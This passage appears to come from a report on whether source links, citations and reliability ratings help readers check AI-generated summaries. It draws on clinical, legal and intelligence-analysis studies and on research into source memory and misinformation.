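The remaining option is to use software to match each sentence to a source passage after the model has written the summary. This works on any summary, even one without citations. However, the software looks for the passage that most resembles the sentence, and the model may have used a different one.

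### How click-to-inspect finds a match

Parambath and colleagues used matching for their click-to-inspect interface, which keeps track of the note behind each summary sentence and searches only that note. It works in five steps:

1. Software splits the note into sentences. It cuts at line breaks, bullets and wide gaps, then uses a standard tool to find where sentences end.
2. A small language model turns each sentence into a vector, a long list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar lists.
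3. The software computes the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and every sentence in the note.
4. It links the summary sentence to the note sentence with the highest score.
5. It marks the summary sentence "verified" if that score is at least 0.70 and "unverified" if it is lower. The reader can click on the sentence either way.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

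cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors' numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The bottom multiplies the vectors' lengths. Suppose the summary sentence has the vector (2, 1, 2) and one sentence in the note has (2, 2, 1). The top is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 and each vector has length 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. If another sentence in the note has the vector (1, −2, 2), its similarity is 4/9, or 0.44. The software would link the summary sentence to the one with similarity 0.89 and mark the match "verified".

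A sentence that reverses the meaning of its source can pass this test. For example, the note might say "Patient stopped taking apixaban in May" and the summary "Patient started taking apixaban in May", which differs by one word. In a simplified version, the first three numbers in each vector represent the patient, the drug and the month, and the fourth is 1 for starting and −1 for stopping. The vectors (5, 5, 5, 1) and (5, 5, 5, −1) have a similarity of 74/76, or 0.97. Real vectors don't have a separate number for each idea, but the content two sentences share can still outweigh a one-word difference that reverses the meaning.

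A doctor who clicked on this sentence would see the mistake at once, but the word "verified" could make doctors less likely to click.

The test can also mark a correct sentence as unverified. The software doesn't expand abbreviations, so "history of stroke" might score below 0.70 against "Hx CVA", which means the same thing.

### What the linked passage leaves out

Readers can't use these links to find omissions, because omitted material has no sentence in the summary to click on. Software could mark the parts of the record that no statement links to, but a good summary leaves out most of the record, so the reader would have to search hundreds of marked passages.

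Links also work poorly for conclusions that depend on several passages. "Kidney function is getting worse" takes at least two test results to support. Click-to-inspect shows only the best-matching sentence, to avoid clutter, so the doctor might see Thursday's high result without Monday's normal one. The link would be correct, but the doctor couldn't tell from it that anything had changed.

Even an accurate link can lead to a source that is wrong or out of date. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues describe Scout, a tool at Duke Health that answers questions about a patient's record and cites sources for its claims. They checked 187 of its claims by hand and judged six unsupported. Some of the errors came from older notes that newer ones contradicted. A doctor who followed a link to one of those older notes would have found that it matched Scout's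 claim.

### Existence, relevance and support

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, is about something else, or is about the right subject but doesn't support the claim. Readers can spot a nonexistent source in seconds, but to check whether a source supports the claim, they have to read the cited passage and compare it with every part of the claim.

Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, asked models to cite papers in PubMed, a database of medical research, when answering questions about rare muscle and nerve diseases. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Of the 577 PubMed ID numbers it gave, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields and 88 (15%) were relevant. A clinician who looked one up would usually find a real paper, and Ahmed and colleagues warn that the clinician might not notice it was about a different disease. The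 models cited from memory, so these figures are weak evidence about tools that retrieve documents first.

The researchers' own system retrieves its evidence first, and all 203 papers it cited were relevant. They had GPT-4.1 compare 200 of the system's claims with the abstracts of the cited papers. The abstract directly supported 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%. The other 46% were on the right topic, but the abstract didn't state them. The paper's summary reports this as "99% claim-support agreement", which counts every claim that the abstract didn't contradict. The full papers may support some of the 46%, but a reader who opened only the abstract wouldn't see that support.

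A legal citation can name the right case but point to a page that doesn't support the statement. Courts have mostly punished lawyers for citing invented cases, which a database search can expose. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) studied a subtler error by changing only the page numbers in real citations, so that they pointed to another part of the same case. Fourteen model configurations then judged whether the cited page supported the statement. They caught at least 93% of errors when the citation pointed to a different case, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions. They missed the others because those pages discussed the right topic.

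The models that caught the most errors weren't necessarily the most useful, because they could also flag many correct citations. GPT-4o caught 61% of the citations with the wrong page but flagged 35% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and flagged 4%. If 10 of 100 citations had the wrong page, GPT-4o would flag about 37 citations, including six of the wrong ones. Claude Opus 4.6 would flag about seven, and roughly half of those would be wrong. A lawyer could use Claude Opus 4.6 to find a few errors quickly, but would still have to read the pages it didn't flag.

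### How often citations support their claims

The largest recent test of a medical tool covers one for consumers. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put about 3,600 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the AI Overviews that appeared above the search results. They estimate that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements that had citations. Of all statements, 20.8% made factual claims without a citation. In one example, a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

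Overviews were also more likely to have no citations on high-risk questions (about 18%) than on low-risk ones (6%). Overviews whose citations supported them better were no more accurate when an AI grader marked them against physicians' criteria. The measures of citation support and accuracy are both imperfect, which could hide a weak relationship, but the result is a reason not to treat good citations as a sign of a correct answer.

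Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models under more favorable conditions, with 222 questions that could be answered from the guidelines. An AI judge decided whether the copied quotations supported every part of each claim. It agreed well with two of the researchers, who labeled 70 cases without seeing its verdicts. The table gives results for four of the models as a share of all their claims.

| Model | Has an exact quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Whole claim supported by something the model read |
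|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

Claude Opus 5 copied its quotations almost perfectly, but they usually covered only part of the claim. In one answer, it recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to prevent preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation gave the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Additions like this made up 347 of the model's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim was stronger than the guideline, for example "must" where the guideline had "should".

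The last column shows that the source often contained the evidence for a claim, but the model had not quoted enough of it. Although this is reassuring about the claims themselves, a busy reader sees only the quotation. Telling the models to quote support for every part of a claim improved most of them somewhat, but their quotations still left out some of the evidence.

These answers were based on web pages and guidelines. The closest figure for patient records comes from Scout, where the chart supported 181 of 187 claims. That is much better, but the claims came from outputs for only five patients, and the reviewers looked for support anywhere in the chart, not just in the linked passage.

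The evidence on legal tools is older or uses a looser measure. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. According to *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), that evaluation counted answers that cited invented sources and "misgrounded" answers, which cited real sources that didn't support them. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) gives examples from Westlaw AI, whose answers wrongly stated in 16 cases that state law allowed voluntary payments to lower an employer's unemployment insurance rate. The answers for Alabama and Florida cited rules on how to appeal a rate. The answer for Virginia stated that the statutes didn't mention the 120-day deadline, but still concluded that state law allowed the payments.

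Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a comparison published in October 2025, is more favorable. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to about 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written each answer. On the quality of cited sources, three specialist legal tools scored 6 points higher on average than ChatGPT. All four products scored higher than lawyers working without generative AI, so human citations aren't a perfect standard either. But the graders scored each answer as a whole, so the results don't show what share of statements the cited sources supported. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, which may have kept weaker products out of the results.

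### Studies of people using links

Parambath and colleagues held half-hour sessions with 46 clinicians in late 2023 and early 2024, using two invented charts. The clinicians gave click-to-inspect an average of 86.25 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, a high score. They chose how many statements to check and had no other interface for comparison. The study didn't measure how quickly or accurately they verified statements, or whether they caught any errors. All three researchers hold equity in the company that developed the interface.

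In Duke's trial of Scout, twenty staff in seven specialties each completed ten tasks based on real patient charts, five with Scout and five with the record alone. Half used Scout first. A typical task took 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without, a reduction of 38%. Senior physicians who didn't know which work had been done with Scout rated both sets about equally accurate and relevant, but rated the Scout set 0.84 points higher for completeness on a ten-point scale.

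This is good evidence that Scout saves time, but it doesn't show whether the links helped, because participants had either Scout with links or no Scout. Those with Scout might have been just as accurate without the links, and faster, because they would have had less to check. A third group using Scout without links would have settled this.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) tested the parts of their tool separately in *Building a Better Lawyer*. In early 2022, they had 206 US law students read three legal complaints and answer questions about them. The students got a one-sentence AI summary, AI highlighting in the complaint, both, or neither. The highlighting showed which words had most influenced the summary, so it connected the summary to its source without a link to click.

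| Help provided | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 1,338 seconds on average |
| Summary only | No significant change |
| Highlighting only | 941 seconds on average, 30% less |
| Both | Faster than no help, but slower than highlighting alone |

Accuracy was between 85% and 88% in every group. The summaries may have been useless because they were so short. One said only that the defendant had discriminated against the plaintiff by giving him different terms of employment because of his race, while the questions asked for details such as the state where a company had an address.

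Two attorneys judged the summaries of 58 of the 100 available complaints ready to publish, and Nielsen and colleagues chose only from those 58. The students therefore had no bad summaries to catch. The study shows that pointing readers to parts of a document can speed up their work, but not that it protects them from errors.

In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked at reliance on wrong answers. They tested o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, with and without tools such as literature search and a clinical calculator. When the model used tools, physicians could see each step. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases and ranked the answers from both versions of o3 and from GPT-4o by how willing they were to adopt them. The totals in this table are calculated from the study's percentages.

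| | With visible tool use | Without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 110 | 70 |
| Wrong answers | 205 | 245 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 49 (24%) | 67 (27%) |
| Right answers not ranked first | 5 (5%) | 37 (53%) |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the version with tools was significantly better at avoiding misplaced trust and distrust. But their test combines the last two rows, and most of the difference comes from the last one. The gap between 24% and 27% could easily be due to chance.

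The ranking also creates some of these errors. One answer always came first, so when all three were wrong, a physician who would have rejected them all still counted as trusting one. And when both versions of o3 were right, at least one of them had to count as distrusted.

Physicians ranked the tool-using version first in 154 cases, and it was wrong in 49 of them, or 32%. This figure is more useful to a hospital than the 24% because it shows how often the answer a physician preferred was wrong. The figure for the version without tools was about two thirds, but that version also gave fewer right answers. Physicians may therefore have preferred the tool-using version for its answers and not for its visible steps. Showing them the same answers with the steps hidden would test whether the steps affected their preference.

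### The limits of spot checks

Readers rarely have time to follow every link. Suppose a summary has 20 statements, two of them wrong, and a reader checks three at random. The chance of missing both errors is 18/20 × 17/19 × 16/18, or about 72%.

| Statements checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Chance of finding both |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 2% |
| 6 | 52% | 8% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
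| 16 | 97% | 63% |

These figures apply only if the reader recognizes every error on opening its link. If the reader misses half of them because the linked passage is on the right topic and looks close enough, the chance of finding an error in three checks drops to about 15%. Finding no errors in three checks is therefore weak evidence that the whole summary is sound.

A doctor can do better by choosing statements to check by topic rather than at random. If five of the 20 statements concern allergies, doses and blood thinners, checking those five will expose every error among them that the doctor can recognize. Clinicians who tried click-to-inspect also liked to check whatever seemed unexpected, but this is less dependable because many errors look ordinary.

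Researchers don't seem to have counted how often doctors, lawyers or analysts open source links, although the software could easily record this. The nearest figure comes from *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), in which 303 people recruited online each asked a chatbot ten questions. Participants checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%, and more than half of those who saw citations never checked any. A "check" only meant hovering over the citation to see the web address. Professionals might check more often because they have more at stake, but they also have less time.

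### Calibration or reassurance?

Links could help readers decide which statements to trust, because readers can check what they doubt, keep what the source supports and reject the rest. But readers may instead see the link, assume that someone or something has already checked the statement, and move on.

Experiments with the public support the worry. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 US adults AI search results on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. People trusted the results more, and were more willing to share them, when reference links were added. The effect was the same whether the links were valid, broken or invented. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, people trusted answers with randomly chosen citations less than answers with valid ones, but more than answers with none. They also rated answers lower when they checked the citations, though they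 may have checked because they already had doubts.

Professionals may be harder to reassure. Duke's participants rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout than without it, although the blinded physicians judged their work with it at least as good. Unfamiliarity with the tool could explain the lower self-ratings. A clinician who tried click-to-inspect said that seeing the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". That comment doesn't settle whether the links help, because easier trust is an improvement only when the summary is right.

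The evidence that links reassure readers is therefore stronger than the evidence that links help them judge which statements to trust, though the evidence for reassurance comes from lay readers. It remains plausible that professionals who open the links judge statements better, but the studies of doctors and law students didn't test whether links help them reject wrong statements.

Designers can reduce the problem by showing the source passage next to each high-risk statement, without requiring a click. The reader still has to compare the two, and the passage has to cover the whole statement. A doctor who saw the aspirin recommendation beside its quotation could notice that the 12 weeks were missing from the quotation, but would have to open the guideline to check whether that figure was correct.

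## Source reliability ratings in intelligence analysis

A source link leads to the passage a statement came from but doesn't show whether the person who made the statement is usually right. Intelligence agencies use a separate label for this. When an informant reports something, an officer grades both the informant and the information, then passes the report to an analyst who may never learn the informant's name.

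### The Admiralty Code

The best-known grading system is the Admiralty Code, which British naval intelligence developed during the Second World War and NATO still uses. It uses a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility.

| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Completely credible |
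| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's past record. The number depends on how well the information fits what the agency already knows, and especially on whether independent sources confirm it. A trusted informant whose story contradicts everything else on file might get A5, while a known liar whose story others confirm might get E1. A new informant with no record gets F, so F isn't a worse grade than E.

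Officers are supposed to choose the letter and the number independently, but research since the 1960s has found that they mostly choose matching pairs, such as A1 or B2. They may be using the source's reputation to judge the information, in which case the number adds little to the letter.

### How people interpret the ratings

*The Effect of Source Reliability and Information Credibility on Judgments of Information* (Kelly and colleagues, 2025) tested how 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public interpret these grades. Participants saw combinations such as A5 with no report attached. They rated from 0 to 100 how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it.

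The letter and the number in the grade both had large effects, of about the same size. A better number raised people's judgments more when the source was reliable. When the two conflicted, participants usually judged trustworthiness by the letter. Analysts rated E1 as more accurate than A5, but the public's accuracy ratings for the two did not differ significantly. The two groups otherwise answered in much the same way, perhaps because the scales are easy to understand or because many of the analysts were also new to them (only 62% said they were familiar with them).

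Participants answered most questions twice, which showed how consistent they were. An earlier study found that people were less consistent when the letter and number conflicted. Kelly and colleagues instead found the most consistent answers for mild mismatches, such as A3. The analysts were least consistent when the letter and number matched, as in A1 or E5.

The disagreement seems to come from how the researchers measured inconsistency. Matching grades tend to produce answers near the ends of the scale, where the earlier measure gave less weight to a gap between two answers and the new one gives it more. Kelly and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

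In a 1975 study, US Army captains read reports with different grades and judged which of two camps was more likely to be attacked. They also separately gave a probability for each grade. In a third of cases, the probabilities did not support the captain's choice of camp. Even if an AI summary preserves every grade, its readers may not use the grades consistently.

Two other studies tested how intelligence analysts change their judgments when they learn how reliable their sources are. Analysts seemed less likely to revise a judgment significantly when they had a lot of material to analyze. But the study with more material also used a five-point reliability scale instead of a two-point one, which could explain some of the difference. If the amount of material is the cause, a short AI summary that includes the reliability ratings could help analysts take them into account.

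### What US rules require

US analysts also have to describe their sources in words. *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206) is a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires a numbered endnote whenever an analyst cites a source directly or a judgment depends on one. The endnote should refer to the most original source suitable for analysis, so that readers don't end up at a summary of a summary.

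The directive also requires a source descriptor wherever a source's quality affects a judgment. The descriptor briefly explains what makes the source more or less credible, such as an informant's access, motives or possible bias. Analysts must take it from the original report, and must disclose and explain any substantial change. An AI system could easily break this rule by shortening "says he heard this from a cousin at the ministry" to "a source with access to the ministry", which would make the informant look much better placed than he is.

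A source summary statement assesses all the sources together. It should explain their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most, and which meaningfully support or contradict each other. ODNI only "strongly encourages" this statement, though it says the statement matters more as the number of sources grows. In a crisis, analysts may send out a report without full sourcing and reissue it with the sourcing up to 30 days later, by which time someone may have acted on the first version.

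In December 2024, ODNI issued ICS 206-01, a standard for citing public and commercial information and the intelligence that analysts produce from it. Federal News Network reports that it replaced a nonpublic 2017 standard. The older version didn't mention AI, according to Pangea Research, while the new one requires analysts to describe an AI tool in enough detail for a reader to judge what it contributed and how far to trust it. Zubic's checklist in *ICS 206–01* includes the tool's name and version, the origin of its training data, and performance measures such as precision and recall.

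Under the standard, a citation for data the provider didn't create should also name the original owner and describe any changes. This matters for AI summaries because a commercial platform may already have combined and rewritten its sources before an analyst's software summarizes them again.

Mason's *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* reproduces the standard's example of a descriptor for generative AI. The descriptor names the platform and quotes the prompt, which requests a formal report on Beijing with citations from *National Geographic*. It shows how the analyst produced the text, but not which statements the magazine supports or whether the model copied them correctly. This makes it closer to a process record than to a source rating.

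### What can go wrong when AI merges rated reports

In an invented example, an AI system summarizes three reports about a factory. One informant, rated B2, saw trucks arriving at night. A new informant, rated F6, says the trucks carried chemicals for weapons. A third informant, rated D4, says the factory will finish a weapon by spring. The summary reads, "The factory receives weapons chemicals at night and will complete a weapon by spring."

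Only the night deliveries are well supported, but the sentence states everything with the same confidence. The reader can't tell that the claim about the weapon comes from a usually unreliable informant, in a report that an officer considered doubtful. The model could have kept this distinction in ordinary words, for example "a reliable source saw night deliveries; an untested source says they were weapons chemicals".

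Averaging a source's letter with its report's number would hide differences that should affect how an analyst treats the report. If software converts A to E into 1 to 5, then A5, E1 and C3 all average 3. For A5, the analyst might ask why a dependable informant is reporting something so surprising. For E1, the analyst could ignore the informant and rely on the sources that confirmed the story. F and 6 should be left out of any average because they mean that nobody could make a judgment, and counting F as 6 would rank a new informant below one known to be unreliable.

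### One informant who looks like three

An AI summary can also make several reports from one informant look like independent confirmation. Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 20% chance of being true, then reads three reports that support it. Each is three times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false.

To combine them, the analyst first converts 20% to odds, which are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. Each independent report multiplies the odds by three:

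odds = 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75

probability = 6.75 / (1 + 6.75) = 87%

If all three reports repeat what one informant said once, the analyst should multiply the odds by three only once, which gives odds of 0.75 and a probability of 43%.

| Where the three reports come from | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Three independent informants | 87% |
| Two independent informants, one of them reported twice | 69% |
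| One informant, reported three times | 43% |

"Three reports indicate" would accurately summarize every row, but the claim is probably true in the first row and probably false in the last. Source links wouldn't expose the problem, because each would lead to a real report that supports the claim. The endnotes that ICD 206 requires might not expose it either. They identify a report and the agency or foreign service behind it, so three reports from one informant can have three different endnotes. An analyst could explain the overlap in the source summary statement, but that statement is optional.

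The Admiralty Code can compound the mistake of treating a repeated report as a new one. Under older NATO wording, a credibility rating of 1 meant that another source had confirmed the information. An officer who makes this mistake may raise the rating to 1, and later readers will see an official grade that supports the error.

Agencies could reduce the risk by giving each informant a permanent code and attaching it to all of that informant's reports. Summarizing software could then count informants instead of reports without revealing anyone's name. This wouldn't help if two informants had heard the same rumor or agreed on a story, so an analyst would still need to ask how each one got the information.

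A failure of this kind happened before the Iraq War. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. In 2005, a US presidential commission found that the US assessment of these factories had relied almost entirely on him and that he had made the story up. The Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 reports based on his claims, so an analyst who searched the files would have found many reports, nearly all of them from one man.

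The commission also found that a second defector had seemed to support the story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had correctly warned in May 2002 that he was a fabricator, but the warning didn't reach the people who used his information. His claims still appeared in a major intelligence estimate that October and in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003.

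People made both mistakes in this case without using a language model. An AI summarizer could make them more often by removing the details analysts need to notice that two reports share a source. It could also make them less often if it had the informants' codes and any warnings, since software can compare 100 reports more easily than a person can.

### AI at the CIA

The CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025, according to Defense One. The Cipher Brief reports that one of the agency's tools, OSIRIS, summarizes open-source material and lets analysts ask a chatbot about it. The agency's planned AI "coworkers" could probably find a judgment that lacks an endnote when they check analysts' drafts, but to find false corroboration, they would need to know which reports came from the same informant.

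Semafor describes the agency's first AI-written intelligence report as produced without human involvement, while Defense One reports only that the agency used AI to generate it. The difference matters because an analyst who chose the sources or checked the draft could have caught problems that a fully automatic process would have missed.

The CIA is still working out how to label AI-generated material, but it is already adopting the technology. Its deputy director has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to evaluate, validate and cite what AI produces, according to The Cipher Brief. *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that a risk-free approach "doesn't exist" and that the agency has to move fast.

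A June 2026 research note in the CIA's journal warns that analysts under time pressure may uncritically accept authoritative-sounding AI assessments, a form of automation bias. It recommends that analysts separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used, and that agencies keep audit logs. The note argues for these measures but presents no new experiment. The measures would record how AI shaped a text, but not whether the informants behind it were reliable.

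*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a flawed report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. An analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story relies on four anonymous sources. A notice that AI had helped prepare the report might have prompted someone to check it, but officers needed to know what evidence connected the cargo to nuclear weapons.

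### An experiment with AI in military intelligence

*The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI helps people analyze a set of sources under time pressure. 29 German soldiers, mostly in their twenties, had 30 minutes to answer questions about the 2017 sarin attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun using 50 news articles. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions with references, shortened each paragraph to one sentence and tagged names and places. The other 15 had a keyword search and saw the first words of each paragraph. Seven experienced military analysts, who had no time limit, supplied the reference answers.

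The AI group scored over 6.5 points higher than the other group on 21 questions worth one to three points each, and its probability estimates were closer to the experts'. The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as the number of people injured. The AI made no significant difference on questions that required an argument or had less clear answers. The AI group was no more confident than the other group.

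The AI search failed on two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the search gave an answer even though none had. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the search always finds a passage that could answer the question. Under other settings, the summarizer also added too much knowledge from the model's training data. Such additions are a particular problem in intelligence work because they don't come from a report, so there is no source to rate.

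The experiment can't show what the summaries contributed, because the soldiers had all the AI features at once. They preferred the summaries to the other features, but that doesn't mean the summaries improved their answers. The experiment also doesn't show whether readers would have noticed a lost rating or a wrong statement, because the articles had no reliability ratings and the researchers didn't plant errors in the summaries.

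Nitzl and colleagues suggest that AI could verify information by comparing sources, since an event becomes more credible when several sources report it. That is true only if the reports are independent. In the Khan Shaykhun articles, for example, Western governments blamed a Syrian air strike with sarin, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a rebel store of poison gas. Ten newspapers that quote the same government give only that government's account, so a system that counted newspapers could favor whichever side got more coverage.

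Very little public evidence shows how intelligence analysts use AI summaries. Kelly and colleagues tested ratings without reports or AI, and Nitzl and colleagues tested AI without ratings, mostly on people who were not yet experienced analysts. No public experiment seems to have given working analysts AI summaries of rated reports and measured whether the ratings changed their conclusions. Agencies may have run such tests in secret, but Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, a research question from a US Air Force intelligence unit, still asks how to verify that AI-written intelligence remains traceable to its sources.

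## Whether readers and records retain the source

A reader may see a source rating or an AI-authorship label on Monday and forget it by the time they make a decision on Friday. Someone may also copy a sentence into a note or briefing without the label.

### How people work out where a memory came from

Psychologists distinguish item memory, which is remembering that you have come across something, from source memory, which is remembering where, when and how. According to the source monitoring framework, the main theory of source memory, people infer a memory's source from its other features. *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2025) lists these features as sensory details, time and place, emotions, and the mental work that produced the thought. For example, a doctor who remembers a patient wincing while describing chest pain can infer that the patient reported it. When a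 memory has few such details, people rely on weaker cues, such as how familiar it feels.

A reader can therefore remember a fact after forgetting its source. A doctor recalls "penicillin allergy" each time the patient needs an antibiotic, which reinforces the memory, but rarely has a reason to recall where the fact came from. The uniform prose of an AI summary also gives the doctor few details to remember the source by.

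The misinformation effect, in which a later text changes what a person recalls, is different from forgetting the source. Suppose a doctor sees a rash on a patient's left arm and then reads a summary that puts it on the right. If the doctor later remembers the rash on the left, but not whether they saw it or read about it, they have forgotten the source, whereas if they remember it on the right, they have the fact wrong. Forgetting the source can contribute to the misinformation effect, since the doctor may remember "right arm" from the summary and mistake it for something they saw.

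### Forgetting which parts AI wrote

Zindulka and colleagues tested source memory with 184 adults in the US and UK. Participants suggested five short ideas for each of eight problems, such as plastic waste in the oceans, and then wrote a sentence about each idea. For half the ideas and half the sentences, they used a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini, a small 2025 model. About a week later, they saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 unfamiliar ones. For each sentence they remembered working on, they said whether they had used AI for the idea and for the wording.

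| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When AI had supplied the idea and participants had written the sentence, they usually claimed the idea as their own, so they identified its source less accurately than chance (50%).

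Participants may have used a sentence's wording to judge who supplied the idea. The test didn't show the original ideas, and 58% of participants said that writing style could help them decide. Someone who recognizes their own wording may assume that the idea was theirs too. This assumption is correct when one source supplied both, so the higher scores in those rows may partly reflect correct guesses.

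Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing. They estimate that participants recognized 86% of their earlier work, but remembered the source of only 39% of the ideas and 62% of the sentences they recognized. For ideas in mixed work, participants rated their confidence at about 80 out of 100 and were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

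A doctor who edits an AI draft also mixes their own work with AI's. If a hospital or court asks months later which parts came from AI, the doctor may honestly misremember, so a record that software makes during the writing is more reliable. Professionals may remember better than these participants, most of whom didn't expect a memory test and had no stake in the answers. But doctors write many similar notes each week, which makes any one harder to remember.

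### When a later summary is wrong

The misinformation effect was well known long before language models. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) recounts a 1974 experiment in which Loftus and Palmer showed people films of car accidents. They asked some viewers how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, and asked others the same question with milder verbs. A week later, the viewers who had heard "smashed" were more likely to remember broken glass, although the films had shown none. In 1978, Loftus, Miller and Burns misled people about a road sign in a series of slides. The false information impaired memory more when people received it just before the memory test than when they received it straight after the slides. This is a concern for professionals who reread a summary just before they decide.

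*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) repeated the road-sign experiment with AI summaries. Participants watched a 25-second animated clip in which a car hits a pedestrian at a junction. Some saw a stop sign there and others a yield sign. One or two days later, they read a summary that named either the right sign or the wrong one, then answered 12 two-choice questions. The analysis covered 328 people. Of those who read the accurate summary, 83.6% chose the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read the misleading one.

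The gap may overstate the harm, because an accurate summary can remind people of what they saw. Karell and colleagues (2025) found that people who read AI summaries recalled more facts than people who read human-written texts, whether or not they knew that AI had written the summaries. Some of Sim and colleagues' participants may also never have noticed the sign, in which case they would have taken the answer from the summary, right or wrong, without any change to a memory. If the two groups were about equal in size, 44.8% is within the margin of error of 50%, though SmarterArticles calls it worse than a coin toss. Participants remembered at least part of the clip, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or at night.

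According to Хусаинов's news article, the wrong detail distorted people's memory regardless of who they thought had written the summary. This is somewhat surprising, because *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) cites older research reporting that people accept misleading details more readily from sources they trust. Participants may have trusted AI and people about equally to describe a road sign. If so, an AI-authorship label would not have protected their memories.

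The researchers planted the wrong sign, so the experiment doesn't show how often summaries contain such mistakes. They separately had GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write 20 summaries of the clips. According to SmarterArticles, 13 contained a critical inaccuracy and 19 didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. Those figures come from one prompt and two nearly identical videos, and describing a video differs from summarizing notes.

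*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (2024) found that a chatbot that collects a person's account may also alter it. This is a risk for intake tools such as AMIE that show patients a summary and invite corrections. A patient may correct a mistake in the summary, or may accept it and repeat it to the doctor.

### An AI-written police report

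*Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways to protect readers. The 432 participants first received an accurate summary of a domestic violence incident. A day later, they read an AI-generated police report on the incident that was either accurate or contained misinformation. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened.

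The misinformation in the AI-generated police report impaired participants' memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. The two safeguards were having participants actively look for errors in the report and having them watch body-camera footage. Spearing and colleagues describe both as "largely effective" at reducing the harm. Their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), refers more cautiously to "partial protection", so some of the harm probably remained.

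Looking for errors may have worked only because these participants had read an accurate account a day earlier. The footage would also help a judge who knew of the incident only from the AI report, because it is a source record and doesn't depend on the judge's memory.

None of these three experiments tested professionals deciding real cases. Professionals can usually reopen the record, while a memory test measures what people know without it. Expertise may also help them reject an implausible detail, though it wouldn't help much with one as plausible as a stop sign. A memory error doesn't always change a decision. A lawyer who misremembers which sign stood at a junction may advise a client wrongly about who was at fault, but the same error wouldn't change how a doctor treats the pedestrian.

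The two misinformation experiments apply most directly to people who knew the facts before they read the AI text, such as a police officer reviewing a draft report on an incident they attended or a doctor signing a draft note after a visit. The experiments suggest that reading the draft can weaken the memory these people need in order to correct it. As with automation bias, writing down the important facts before opening the draft would probably help.

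### Labels lost in copying

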